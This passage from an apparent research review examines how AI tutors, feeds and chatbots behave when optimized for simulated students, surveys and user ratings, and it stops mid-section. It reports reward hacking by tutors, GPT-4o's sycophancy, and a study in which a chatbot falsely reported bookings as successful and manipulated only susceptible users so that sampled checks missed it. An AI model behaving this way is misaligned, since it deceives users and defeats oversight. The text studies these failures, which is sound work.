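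A more realistic simulated student might help. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor whose reward came from a model trained to behave like real chess students. In a study with people, this tutor did better on all three measures than one whose reward came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. The paper presents this as a proof of concept. In the GPT-5.4 version, the reward scored the move the student chose right after reading the tutor's advice. This is an open-book test like TutorRL's, and it would remain one even with a more realistic student.

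### Shortcuts in medicine and science lessons

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinTutor-R1*, trained a tutor to lead groups of medical students through a case, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. In early experiments they rewarded the tutor when the simulated students reached the correct diagnosis, and it learned to reveal the diagnosis early. When they gave more weight to friendliness, it sometimes softened or skipped corrections when a student's reasoning would have endangered a patient. The second shortcut is more worrying because the unsafe behavior looked like politeness.

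The final reward used by He and colleagues scores teaching, analysis and medical accuracy separately, and imposes a large penalty for a serious safety or formatting failure, whatever the other scores. The penalty applied to 8–12% of dialogues early in training and to under 2% later. This drop probably reflects safer tutoring, but it would also occur if the tutor had learned to make mistakes that the AI judge missed. They also had independent AI agents check the tutor's drafts for errors. In a study with 200 medical students, the tutor received the highest average rating, but ratings don't measure whether the students became better at diagnosis.

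Penalizing an AI tutor for giving answers away can also backfire. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children. They rewarded it for raising the level of thinking and holding the child's interest, and in one version they also penalized it for using key scientific terms before the child did. The tutor leaked key terms in 23.3% of test dialogues with the penalty and 13.3% without it. It brought the simulated child to the right idea without leaking in 43.3% of dialogues with the penalty and 63.3% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints.

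The test had only 30 questions, though, and the difference in leaks, 7 dialogues against 4, could easily be chance. Searching for key terms is also a narrow measure, because it would find no leak if a tutor explained photosynthesis from start to finish without using the word.

All these simulated students were willing to be taught, but real students often just want the answer. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors on 240 mathematics problems with simulated students who pressed for the solution. The tutors had the solution and instructions not to reveal it, but under the most effective kind of pressure they revealed it in 74% of conversations on average.

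Such students were surprisingly hard to simulate. Models told to extract the answer often cooperated with the tutor or solved the problem themselves, which made the students look more successful than they were. Zhao and colleagues had to train a model specially for the role. Developers who test a tutor only with an ordinary language model as the student may therefore overestimate both how well the tutor resists pressure and how much it teaches. Tutors gave away the answer less often when they reasoned about their teaching before replying, or when a second agent checked each reply and a third rewrote any that revealed the answer.

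### Practice with AI and exams without it

Human learners can copy answers from a chatbot as easily as a simulated student can, so the work they do with AI is weak evidence of what they have learned. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Some used a version much like ordinary ChatGPT, while others used one designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of solutions. Compared with practice without AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the protective one.

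The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only a textbook and notes. The protective version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better than the textbook group. Practice grades had ranked the two versions in the right order, but had wrongly made both look far better than no AI. A developer who rewarded practice grades would have trained for an improvement that disappeared when students no longer had the chatbot.

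*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary use. It analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, comparing problems that were easier or harder to hand to AI, and supervised with unsupervised work. Generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Because the study was observational, other changes over those years could have contributed, but it covers far more students than any trial.

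Using AI doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. More students in the AI group than in the other group broke the rules on this test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the difference to 0.15. On a test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the difference was 0.21, though this could be due to chance. The average effect in 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes reviewed was 0.19.

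The essay results show why the tests had to be taken without AI. Students who had AI write their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than students who worked without it. A week later, when everyone's comparison was based on unaided writing, they scored 0.14 standard deviations lower than the students who had worked without AI. The study's percentages imply that only six or seven students used AI this way, and they had chosen to, so the exact figures mean little. But randomized experiments support the general pattern. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using AI for help instead of answers, and in four of them this raised later test scores.

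Targets inside learning software can mislead in the same way. Many programs let pupils move on once they have "mastered" a skill, for example by getting three questions right in a row. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found that a mastery rule led more pupils to reach three in a row but did not by itself improve results on a later test. Adding an AI tutor to the mastery routine produced some later gains, but these were only marginally significant and mostly on material pupils had practised.

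### Felt learning and tested learning

Tests take time, so a company may be tempted to ask learners whether they are learning instead. Asher, Cao and Carvalho tested how well learners' answers match their test results in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026). They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a fence around three sides of a field. Each tried three harder fence problems. After every attempt, some participants saw only the correct equation, some also read a standard explanation, and some read an AI's explanation of their own mistake as well. The rest talked with an AI tutor that asked questions until they found the answer or ran out of turns.

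On questions like the ones they had practised, people who had talked with the tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who had read explanations, a barely significant difference. They had no advantage on two other questions, one testing the original skill and one combining several skills. Yet they rated the session 0.52 standard deviations higher for how well it had prepared them. Their sessions also averaged 13.3 minutes, against about 7 for the others, so some of the advantage may have come from spending longer on the problems.

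The three groups that received an explanation or tutoring rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective than did the group that saw only the correct equation, but their test scores were not reliably higher.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) goes further and argues that the features that earn an AI tutor high ratings undermine learning, which it calls a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion". Smooth conversation, for example, can feel like understanding while removing the struggle that learning requires. This can happen, but it does not hold as a general rule. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, learners learned slightly more from the method they preferred and found less frustrating. In the undergraduate trial, access to AI raised test scores but did not change students' ratings of their own knowledge.

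Ratings can therefore overstate or understate learning, and the size of the error depends on the product's design. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared three forms of structured AI help with a baseline. People in the baseline group felt they understood the first task well but got the lowest grades in the study. With a design based on explanations addressed to one's future self, felt understanding closely matched performance. A developer who chooses between designs by asking users how much they learned may thus reject one that gives people a more accurate view of their own knowledge in favor of one that leads them to overestimate it.

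### Growth on a named test

Schools and companies like to report growth on a test that parents and officials recognize. If every pupil used the product, this growth is very weak evidence that the product works, because pupils also learn from their teachers. A randomly assigned comparison group solves this problem but leaves others, as a trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, illustrates.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In daily remedial mathematics sessions, pupils used Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach rather than give answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than the comparison group's. The estimated effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 standard deviations.

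Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, chose the larger figure, 0.14, writing in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, "That's the number I want to anchor on." Khan Academy had no part in the trial, and Khan says that the figure is adjusted and comes from a secondary analysis. It is a fair estimate of what regular use might achieve. The smaller figure is more useful to a school deciding whether to buy the product, because the school can't count on its pupils using it more than pupils in the trial did.

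Neither figure shows that the AI tutor helped, because the pupils received the exercises and the chatbot together, and the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Asher and colleagues report that the median pupil in the trial messaged the chatbot on only a third of practice days, and that only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or step of reasoning. Khan had already called the AI tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat. Low use is common. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program whose pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the planned two half-hour sessions.

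A British trial found a larger effect. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the pupils who took the first test didn't take the last one, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%).

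If scores were roughly normally distributed and the extra pupils who left the comparison group had all been among the strongest, the advantage would shrink by about half, to around 1.4 marks. Uneven dropout alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result. It is harder to know how the pupils would have scored on a science test unlike the one they were revising for. In the fence experiment, a report that covered only the questions resembling the practice would have shown a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, and readers would not have known that the gain didn't extend to other questions. For a pupil about to sit a GCSE, a gain on GCSE questions is useful even if it is narrow. But a company that advertises the gain as better understanding of science needs a transfer test with new problems that its tutor didn't prepare pupils for.

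## Satisfaction surveys and ratings as targets for feeds and chatbots

Companies have for years optimized feeds and chatbots for users' answers to questions such as "Was this video worth your time?", because these questions are easy to ask. Unlike the questions on a mathematics test, they have no right answers. The evidence comes from live products with millions of users, which makes it more realistic than the tutoring simulations. But companies did much of the research on their own products and chose what to publish.

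### From one question to a ranked feed

Most large feeds rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and watch time. A click doesn't show whether the person was glad to have clicked, so many platforms also ask. In January 2026 Meta described how it does this for Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos:

1. **Ask.** Each day the system picks viewing sessions at random and shows one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5.
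2. **Weight.** Analysts weight the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied.
3. **Predict.** A small model learns from the answers, simplified to yes or no, to predict what any user would say about any video.
4. **Rank.** Videos with a high prediction get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray says that predicting someone's survey answer uses the same technology as predicting whether they will click. Meta's survey model also takes the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs, so to a large extent it recombines engagement signals to match the survey better.

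The models' predictions still match users' answers only loosely. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules picked as matching a user's interests, 48.3% did so according to the user. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks were still wrong. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that on one platform the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. By the arithmetic used earlier for the best of 100 chatbots, the video with the highest prediction out of 100 would be 2.5 standard deviations above average on the prediction but only 0.5 on the answer. Part of that gap is due to noise in the answers, which no model could predict.

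Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, give the ranking formula for another system of this kind. They work at Meta, and their question asks how likely viewers are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, then

final score = base score + boost − demotion

A video gets a fixed boost when p is above 0.76. When p is below 0.38, it is demoted by β × (0.38 − p), where β is a constant. Videos in between keep their base score. The researchers chose the lower threshold so that 60% of the predicted negatives would be correct. They left out neutral answers, so about 40% of demoted videos would be ones the viewer had answered positively about. The fixed boost limits the optimization pressure because a video gains nothing when p rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

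### Who replies

Very few people answer these surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows its question on about 0.5% of video views and that viewers respond less than 2% of the time, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

People who answer satisfaction surveys tend to be more satisfied than those who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that response rates rose with satisfaction in a large recommender system at Google, where users answered roughly 2% of surveys. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) found a similar pattern in customer support chats. It used a model to estimate each customer's satisfaction from the transcript,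 and the estimates averaged 3.62 for the 537 sessions with a returned survey and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. If the estimates are right, the survey overstated average satisfaction by about two-thirds of a point.

The usual correction is *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights each reply by 1 divided by the probability of getting it. Suppose half of a feed's viewers are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied viewers and 1% of dissatisfied ones reply. Three-quarters of the replies will then come from satisfied viewers. With the weighting, each reply from a satisfied viewer counts for about 33 people and each reply from a dissatisfied viewer counts for 100, so the estimated share of satisfied viewers returns to one half.

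Google's version trains one model to predict both whether a user will answer a survey and how satisfied the user is. Training gives more weight to errors on responses from users who were unlikely to answer. The researchers capped these weights so that a few very unlikely responses wouldn't dominate, and accepted that some bias would remain. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell most among users who seldom answer surveys and rose slightly among those who answer most.

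The correction depends on predicting who will reply from what the company knows, such as a user's history, the topic of the video and the time of day. In the example above, if nothing the company knows separates satisfied viewers from dissatisfied ones, the model will give everybody a 2% chance of replying, so all the weights will be equal and the estimate will stay at three-quarters. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) warns that when satisfaction itself determines who replies, adjusting for known characteristics can fail, and can even add bias if satisfaction also affects those characteristics. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their replies until the known characteristics were closely balanced, which is good practice but can't rule out either problem.

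*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that even a randomized A/B test has nonresponse bias if the survey is optional. If a new version of the feed made dissatisfied viewers half as likely to reply, the share of satisfied replies would rise from 75% to 86% without anyone becoming more satisfied. A system optimized for survey results could end up raising its score this way, for instance by losing unhappy users before the question appears. The timing of the question matters for the same reason. Kuaishou asks only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away immediately never see the question. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey whether or not people had skipped the video.

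### Validation before and after the question became a target

Of these studies, *Retentive Relevance* did the most to validate its question before using it. The researchers interviewed eight people about how they understood the question. They then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, along with separate samples for two older questions, which asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time and how well it matched their interests. Users' average answers to the new question correlated .63 with their answers about time and .58 with their answers about interests, so the three questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

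They also tested criterion validity by predicting who would come back the next day. A model with detailed data on each user's behavior was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83.0%. Adding the answer to "worth your time" left it at 78.0%, and adding the answer to the interest question Meta uses for Reels brought it to 78.2%, which was not a significant gain.

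This is an impressive result for a single question, but the criterion was whether people returned to the platform, which suits a company that wants them back. People also return to things they wish they used less, so the result doesn't show that a high rating means the video was good for the viewer.

The researchers then added the prediction to the live ranking for a 14-day A/B test. Sessions per user rose by about three in every 10,000 (0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points). Complaints changed more, with viewers reporting 1.36% less content and marking 2.6% fewer videos as "not interested". These outcomes are separate from the survey, so they are useful evidence that the ranking improved. However, the reported results don't include answers to the survey question, and the researchers did not repeat the validation among people whose feeds the question had already shaped.

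Meta reported that in tests of the change to Reels with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The change in ratings shows that the system can raise the score it aims at, on real answers as well as predicted ones. It is weaker evidence that people were watching videos that interested them more, because Meta reports no new check on what the answers meant.

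Google's researchers assumed from the start that survey answers were the truth about satisfaction, so there was no earlier validation to repeat. Li and colleagues checked Kuaishou's question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", against behavior and found that viewers who said they were satisfied also watched and interacted more than usual. But the company introduced the survey because it thought behavior was a poor guide to satisfaction, so agreement with behavior can't show that the survey is better. After a seven-day test, satisfied answers had risen by 0.5% to 0.9%. A later paper, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), uses the same questionnaire data, without further validation, as an approximate ground truth for judging a different ranking method.

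Researchers could easily repeat the validation by comparing users of the new ranking with a group still on the old one, to see whether the answers predict return equally well in both. The two groups might differ. For example, a viewer may say they would come back for more documentaries because they like to think of themselves as someone who watches them. This hardly affects the results while the feed shows few documentaries. But if the feed starts picking videos for their predicted answers, it will show more videos like these, and a high answer will predict return less well.

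### What survey-based ranking has achieved

Cunningham and colleagues still give the fullest account of industry practice, based on a workshop with 18 participants from seven platforms, several universities and an institute. By 2024, five of the seven platforms were already using predicted answers to survey questions about individual items to help rank content. Several platforms said that at least one such prediction was associated with users staying longer on the platform, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

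The best public result at that time came from a 15-day test in 2020, in which Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. Likes and comments come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, but a platform can choose at random whom to survey, which makes survey results harder to game.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Participants said people rarely give anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room to detect improvement. YouTube responded with a scale whose top options were "very good," "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding." Platforms also choose questions based on the results they produce. Former employees have said that Facebook picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That makes the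 question useful for reducing misinformation, but its agreement with those measures is not independent evidence of validity, since it was chosen for that agreement.

Later results from Kuaishou and Meta supply some of the public evidence missing in 2024. Survey-based ranking can raise retention, but the gains with published figures are tiny, at 0.03% more sessions in *Retentive Relevance* and about 0.04% on Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure. Platforms can also use surveys to avoid bad experiences. *USM* (2024), from TikTok, describes a system that predicts negative answers to in-feed surveys and uses those predictions in ranking.

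Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually shift broader outcomes, such as wellbeing and polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 6,300 people in each group, so a small company would usually miss it. The researchers warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on wellbeing, since experiments on individual users can't capture changes in what publishers produce. But given these results, a 5% rise in high ratings for single videos is no reason to expect a noticeable rise in life satisfaction.

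### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. A ranking system can't observe whether an interaction is meaningful, so the company counted likes, comments and other responses instead. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a significant comment thirty. Ten long comments in an argument therefore counted as much as 300 likes.

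This is the mismatch between test weights and inference weights described earlier. The point system could give a comment from an angry stranger the same weight as one from an old friend, even though the stranger's comment matters very little to the stated aim and the friend's matters a great deal. Getting more comments was also easier than deepening friendships.

Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, told Hendrix that many publishers said the incentives were leading them to publish things they weren't proud of.

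Facebook kept some users on the old ranking so it could compare how the two groups said they felt. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results from leaked documents. In one test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In large samples, the effects on satisfaction with the feed, on its relevance and on whether it showed people who were important to the user were not significant, or barely so. The last of these measures is the most informative because it is closest to what Facebook said it wanted. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing after six months.

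In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop said they also ranked political and health posts differently from other posts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots get a much more direct signal than feeds, since users can click a thumbs up or down under any reply. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

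OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

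OpenAI's usual tests largely failed to reveal the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before release. It released the model based on the favorable results, despite the testers' vague unease.

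The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to fully restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

The A/B test could not have provided much protection, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and training had already pushed the model towards replies that earn approval. The testers' judgment was less precise, but the model had not been trained to please them.

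The evidence does not show how much of the problem the thumbs data caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that several changes may have contributed, and published no comparison of the model with and without the new reward. It also defended the signal, noting that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests that the signal is better for finding bad replies than for choosing between good ones. Users often click thumbs down because they noticed a specific fault, but they may click thumbs up only because the reply was pleasant to read.

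Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good.

### How people rate a flattering chatbot

The update suggests that users reward flattery, but it was not a controlled experiment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three controlled experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

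The researchers first measured how common flattery was. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

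In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-round live chat with a model set up either to endorse their actions or not to. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the effect of the endorsing version in points.

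| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

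In the live chat, flattery raised rated quality about as much as it lowered participants' willingness to make amends. A developer who saw only the ratings would pick the flattering model and not learn about the lower willingness. Participants also trusted that model more, and many described such models as "objective" or "fair". The effect on behavior extended somewhat beyond the rating scales, to the messages participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received the critical advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering advice.

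People who were told that the advice came from an AI rated it lower than the same advice attributed to a human, but it changed their judgment just as much. A warmer or more mechanical style made no difference to their judgment either. In these experiments, the flattery therefore lay in what the model said about the user's conduct, so a developer could not remove it by toning down the language.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have marked the critical model down rather than marking the endorsing one up, though a company choosing between the two by their ratings would still pick the endorsing one. In the live chat, no independent judge had decided who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The "dependence" in the title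 refers to trust and a stated intention to return after one conversation. The experiments did not follow people over weeks of use, which would be needed to measure lasting dependence or the effect of AI advice on wellbeing.

### Training on feedback that users can be led to give

An earlier study suggested that training on user feedback might cause worse problems than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from language models simulating users. In some conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the chatbot lower for mentioning it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In others, it learned to encourage harmful choices when the user rewarded it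 for doing so.

The researchers then made only a small share of the simulated users responsive to this kind of influence. Even when the share was 2%, the model learned to recognize those users from what they said about themselves and behaved well with nearly everyone else. A small random sample of conversations could therefore miss the problem. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to training helped little. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

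These results depend on how the simulated users behaved, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behavior. Later evidence makes it more plausible that real users reward some of this behavior too. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed questionable conduct, and the effect was not confined to an unusually vulnerable group. A reward from real users also probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Neither case shows a deployed chatbot picking out susceptible users, and that result still comes only from simulations.

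Some developers have become more careful with user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also built models to predict user reactions, including thumbs up, thumbs down and "love" emojis, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. It used only two of these predictions, for a thumbs up and for continuing the conversation, to select training examples. The team considers it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

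This reduces direct optimization for thumbs-up clicks, but the project's stated goal was engagement. The team compared each new model with the current one in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. If people return more readily to flattering chatbots, as participants in the experiments said they would, repeated tests of this kind could favor flattery even if no reward used in training favored it.

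### Rating inflation in online marketplaces

Ratings can also drift upwards when nobody trains a system on them. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) studied a large online marketplace where clients hire freelancers and rate them with up to five stars. Over about a decade, average ratings climbed until most freelancers were close to the maximum. Better work can't explain all of the rise, because clients who wrote similar reviews gave more stars in later years.

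One explanation for rising freelancer ratings is that clients don't want to hurt the person they are rating. A below-average rating makes a freelancer lose future work, so a mildly disappointed client gives an average rating or better. This raises the average, and a rating that used to be harmless becomes damaging. The next disappointed client then has to give a higher rating to avoid doing harm. This pressure should be weaker for AI products because a thumbs down for a chatbot doesn't threaten anyone's income, although someone who is fond of a companion chatbot may hesitate to give one for a similar reason.

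The marketplace also asked clients for private feedback that freelancers could not see. Clients were more candid there, and some who gave high public ratings privately said they had been dissatisfied. The private scores did not inflate in the same way at first, but they began to rise after the marketplace started showing them, in aggregate, on freelancers' profiles.

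## Wellbeing and symptom scales as targets for chatbots and companions

Besides using star ratings and thumbs-up clicks to rate the service, companion and therapy chatbots ask users about themselves, such as how a conversation left them feeling or how depressed they have been for the past two weeks. These questions are closer to what the companies say they want to improve, but a chatbot that talks to someone every day has many chances to influence the answers. There is still no good public evidence on what happens when developers train a chatbot on a full wellbeing or depression scale. The nearest evidence comes from company statements, a pilot study without a control group, two large randomized trials and a national therapy service that has worked to a questionnaire target for years.

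### What the companies have disclosed

Replika asks users how a conversation makes them feel, but they can close the question without answering. The company doesn't say how it uses the answers in training or how much weight it gives them.

The question covers how a user's feelings change over a few minutes. A woman who talks about her drinking and decides to see a doctor may answer that she feels worse, while a man who spends the evening hearing that his divorce was entirely his wife's fault may answer that he feels better. If those answers were the reward, training would favor conversations like the man's, even though both users answered truthfully.

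Slingshot AI's therapy app, Ash, may use a longer horizon. According to the company's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, Slingshot first trained the model on behavioral health data. Its clinicians then fine-tuned the model, for example on when to challenge a user and when to end a conversation. Finally, Ash uses reinforcement learning on "immediate and longer-term signals" from conversations.

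The announcement doesn't say what the longer-term signals are. They could be return visits, progress on a user's goals or something else, and each would train the app to behave differently. Ash gives its users depression and anxiety questionnaires, but Slingshot has not said that it trains on the scores.

### Falling symptom scores in the Ash pilot

Slingshot's pilot study shows how hard it would be to interpret such scores as a reward. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 American adults who had responded to adverts for Ash. All scored at least 10 on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21. They answered both questionnaires at the start, every two weeks until week 6, and at week 10. The lead author runs clinical research at Slingshot, and another author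 sits on its advisory board.

Average PHQ-9 scores fell from 15.5 to 10.8 by week 6 and 10.2 by week 10. GAD-7 scores fell from 13.1 to 9.5 and 9.4 over the same periods. A fall of about 5 points on the PHQ-9 would matter a great deal to patients if Ash had caused it.

Hull and colleagues used a statistical model to group users by how their depression, anxiety, social support and daily activity changed together. It produced three groups: 48% who barely changed, 42% who improved gradually and 10% who improved rapidly. The split is useful because the average hides how many users got little benefit. But the model built the groups from the changes themselves, so the improvement in two of them is not additional evidence that Ash works. Such models can also produce separate groups when outcomes actually vary continuously.

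The study had no control group, so several other things could have lowered the scores. One is regression to the mean. If people's scores vary around a stable average, the expected fall for a group chosen for its high scores is

(1 − r) × (average score at entry − usual average)

where r is the correlation between scores at entry and at follow-up. Suppose the people who might answer such an advert usually average 10 on the PHQ-9, and r is 0.6. A group that enters at 15.5 would then fall by 0.4 × 5.5, or 2.2 points, with no treatment at all. Repeated asking could account for another 0.7, the drop that Anvari and colleagues found on a nearly identical scale. Many users were also getting other help, since 24% were in psychotherapy and 36% were taking psychiatric medication.

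Dropout could add to the apparent improvement. Only 305 of 1,808 user records met all the conditions for inclusion. One condition was a second questionnaire, so the results leave out anyone who gave up on Ash before answering it. Of the included users who stopped having sessions before week 6, only 22% had improved before they stopped. For example, if half of a group improves by 8 points and half doesn't change, the true average improvement is 4 points. But if 80% of the improved users and only 40% of the others answer the final questionnaire, the average among those who answer is 5.3 points.

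Finally, users may have wanted to please Ash. They answered the questionnaires in the app, so they were in effect reporting back to it. One question asked how far they agreed that they would like Ash to be proud of them. Hull and colleagues included it to measure whether users keep the chatbot's guidance in mind, as patients do with a good therapist's. Someone who agrees also has a reason to report feeling better. Users who felt a stronger bond with Ash at week 2 improved more by week 6. The bond may have helped them, but the same result would appear if users who were fond of Ash gave more positive answers to every question.

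Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could reflect placebo effects or spontaneous recovery. They compare it with three published estimates, and Ash's users did better than all of them: a 16% average improvement in control groups, a placebo effect of 0.28 standard deviations for digital treatments, and a 12.5% rate of spontaneous remission.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. In the meta-analysis that Hull and colleagues cite for the first figure, 16% is the share of people on waiting lists whose scores fell by at least half, not their average improvement. The placebo estimate comes from studies of anxiety, not depression. Hull and colleagues also compare Ash's effect of 0.93 standard deviations on depression with 0.61 for psychotherapy. The psychotherapy figure is the difference between treated and control groups, while Ash's is a change from before to after, which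 includes any improvement people would have made without Ash.

On the PHQ-9, a placebo effect of 0.28 is about 1.4 points. Together with the 2.2 and 0.7 points above, that would explain 4.3 points of the 4.7-point change by week 6. The three effects probably overlap, because people given a placebo also regress to the mean and answer repeatedly, and the 2.2-point figure is based on invented inputs. Ash may well have helped. Users also reported spending time with people from outside their household more often, up from 1.4 times a week at the start to 2.2 at week 6. A passing good mood is harder to credit for this change, though it was still self-reported and there was no control group.

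Of these alternative explanations, regression to the mean and repeated asking lower scores by roughly the same amount whatever the chatbot does, so a developer can remove their effect by randomly assigning users to two versions and comparing the scores. Dropout and users' wish to please depend on how the chatbot behaves, so training could increase both. A version that drove away its unhappiest users before week 6, or made the rest fonder of it, would earn a higher reward.

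### Momentary mood and later wellbeing

Two trials by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues surveyed people immediately after conversations and again weeks later. Both trials randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation, so they are much better evidence of cause than the Ash pilot. Neither trial involved training a model on the answers.

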